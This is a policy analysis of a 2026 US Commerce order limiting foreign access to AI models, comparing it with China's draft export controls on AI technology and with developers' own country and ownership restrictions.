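Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a specified activity. BIS sends such letters fairly often and has used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, usually before publishing a broader rule. The letters work faster than a public rule announced in advance, which gives buyers time to stock up. Nobody seriously disputes that BIS may send them.

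Earlier letters had dealt with particular buyers, but this one covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before the text was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and its text made the government's case look weaker. Commerce had cited § 744.22 of the dual-use regulations, which concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It did not explain what military-intelligence use it feared, or how that section could apply to civilians in allied countries such as Norway.

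Commerce also cited a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This provision is a better fit, since an advanced AI model is clearly an emerging technology. But it applies only if there is an export to control, which again depends on what counts as a release.

On 23 June a legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington. Commerce lifted the order a week later. The Harvard analysis calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems about right. The power to send letters is secure, but the claim that using a model counts as an export is doubtful, and it is hard to defend applying a provision on a few countries' intelligence services to all foreigners.

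Secrecy made the order harder to obey and to challenge. A company told that its product is dangerous needs to know why before it can fix it, and other developers needed to know whether their models were next. Anthropic said it favours a government power to block unsafe models, through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, with outside assessment of the risk and protection against political favouritism. The order fell well short of the procedural standards that both sides demand in the UN debate on export controls. Commerce published no reasons and did not treat like cases alike, or at least never explained why GPT-5.5 was different.

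### Allies outside the list

The order became an issue at the G7 and in the European Union, where allies had more grounds for complaint than in most disputes over American controls. Poland had objected to its tier under the Diffusion Rule, but that tier was still above China's. In June 2026 a Polish hospital was excluded just as a Chinese intelligence officer was, and it lost the service without notice. A company that buys an American part under ITAR keeps the part if Washington later refuses a re-export, but a customer of a hosted model loses all use of it when the developer turns it off.

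The trusted-partner list solved this for the organisations on it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access to Mythos 5 only in September 2026, three months after the selected partners. ENISA helps member states deal with cyberattacks, so few European bodies had a stronger reason to want the model. A delay matters more here than it would for a radar, because whoever first gets a model that finds flaws older ones miss can repair those flaws before attackers learn of them. European networks run much of the same software as American ones.

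A supplier that fears misuse has good reason to start with a short list of organisations it knows and add others as it learns what the model can do. AUKUS exporters also rely on a list of authorised users, but an Australian company can read the conditions for joining that list and apply. A European agency cannot learn from a bare list of names what it would have to change to qualify.

### China's Announcement No. 48

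On 16 October 2026, four months after the June order, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 23 of them under AI, 12 under solar power and five under biomedicine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited and the other 26 restricted, which means exporting them would require a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment.

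The draft combines several kinds of threshold. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Officials can check the number of parameters more easily than the number of operations used in training, because anyone with the model file can count the parameters. But parameter count is no better than training operations as a measure of ability, and a developer can stay below the threshold by building a slightly smaller model.

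Other thresholds depend on the data or the purpose. Yuyuan Tantian's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, explains that China would prohibit the export of any model trained on what its law calls core data, whatever the model's size, and restrict models trained on "important" data. It would also restrict AI agents above a certain performance level, and prohibit them if they were built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for using AI to find software flaws. The restriction on finding flaws resembles Wassenaar's troubled controls on intrusion software, because defenders also search for flaws.

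One part is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology from China must first register the deal with the Ministry of Commerce. The duty applies in these cases:

- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses the technology for use abroad.
- A foreign party becomes the owner or controller of technology held in China.
- The ministry notifies the company that it must register.

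Deals that had begun but not finished also count. The exporter must name the recipient and its country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered within a week and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

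The ministry also answered the question that divided Commerce and its critics in June. Its spokesperson said that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, as Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports. Remote use does not count. Suppose the bank in Mumbai is choosing between a leading closed American model and a Chinese model with more than 2 trillion parameters:

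| How the bank gets the model | American model under 4E091, had BIS enforced it | Chinese model under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Over the internet, from servers in the developer's own country | No licence | No licence |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, with exceptions for favoured companies | Automatic licence |
| As a copy on the bank's own servers | Licence | Licence |
| By downloading weights released to everyone | No licence | None if already public; automatic licence for a new release |

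The two governments thus drew nearly the same line, and the June order was the exception. Under the Chinese rules, a developer needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank but can get an automatic one to publish the same model for the whole world. This difference makes sense if the ministry's aim is less to keep the models from foreigners than to track who owns the technology and who profits from it. The ministry says it wants to support open AI development, and Chinese developers have won many foreign users by giving their models away.

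### Whether China ranks recipients

The ministry's spokesperson said the revision was routine and did not target any country, region or organisation. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this with the United States, which sorted countries into tiers in 2025, and with Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies to control the supply of AI technology.

The thresholds support the claim, since they are about models, data and uses. But the ministry promises "more convenience and support" (in translation) for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. This is a mild preference based on the recipient's membership, like the easier treatment that Wassenaar members get under some of BIS's country groups. China has objected to this kind of arrangement at the UN.

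Licensing decisions could introduce much more ranking of countries. The announcement gives no guidance on how to treat an application for Brazil compared with one for Japan. Officials will know the destination and recipient of every registered deal, and in August China singled out the United States for strict review of drone exports. Even a rule that names no country can produce a ranking if officials apply it differently to each one. Outsiders will find that hard to see unless the ministry publishes its refusals.

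### The developers' own lists

American developers were turning users away by country long before the June order. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and China is on neither. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places it does not serve.

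Under these terms, a Chinese student in Paris can open an account, but a Chinese-owned software company in Singapore cannot. The June order would have excluded both, but the company only because it was foreign. The ownership test is closer to BIS's chip rules. It also makes more sense as a guard against distillation, which a company is more likely to attempt than a student.

Developers enforce these limits with internet addresses, phone numbers and payment details, all of which a determined user can disguise. The distillation that Anthropic complains of shows how extensive this evasion can be. A developer can also change its list overnight, and a customer who thinks the list unfair cannot appeal to a court or ministry. Still, such checks are probably the only practical way to apply any government rule about hosted models. If Commerce sends another such letter, the developer that receives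 it will need to know its customers much better than Anthropic did.

### How long a refusal lasts

A customer who is refused a model can look for a comparable one elsewhere, and the best alternative is usually one with open weights. Once someone has downloaded it, no government or developer can take it back. How far closed models lead open ones is therefore the most useful measure of foreign availability for AI.

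Refusing to supply a model delays a capable buyer until an open model catches up, and how long that takes depends on the task. The task at issue in June was finding minor software flaws, and Anthropic said other public models could do it as well as Fable 5. But the one it named, GPT-5.5, is also American, so Commerce could have sent OpenAI a letter too.

Even a short delay can be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. This is the strongest argument for a trusted-partner list, but it depends on the supplier bringing in defenders quickly, and ENISA spent three months of that time waiting for access.

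Refusals can also push buyers toward models with less oversight. A company in Jakarta that loses an American model can install an open one from DeepSeek or MiniMax, which runs without the developer's monitoring or 30-day records and which nobody else can switch off. Gulf governments similarly escaped American inspections by buying Chinese drones.

Foreign availability could also fall. It depends partly on Chinese developers publishing their weights, and under the draft catalogue they would need a licence before releasing their largest new models. The ministry promises to grant these licences automatically. If it stopped doing so, customers refused American models would have fewer open models to turn to, and the refusal would probably last longer.
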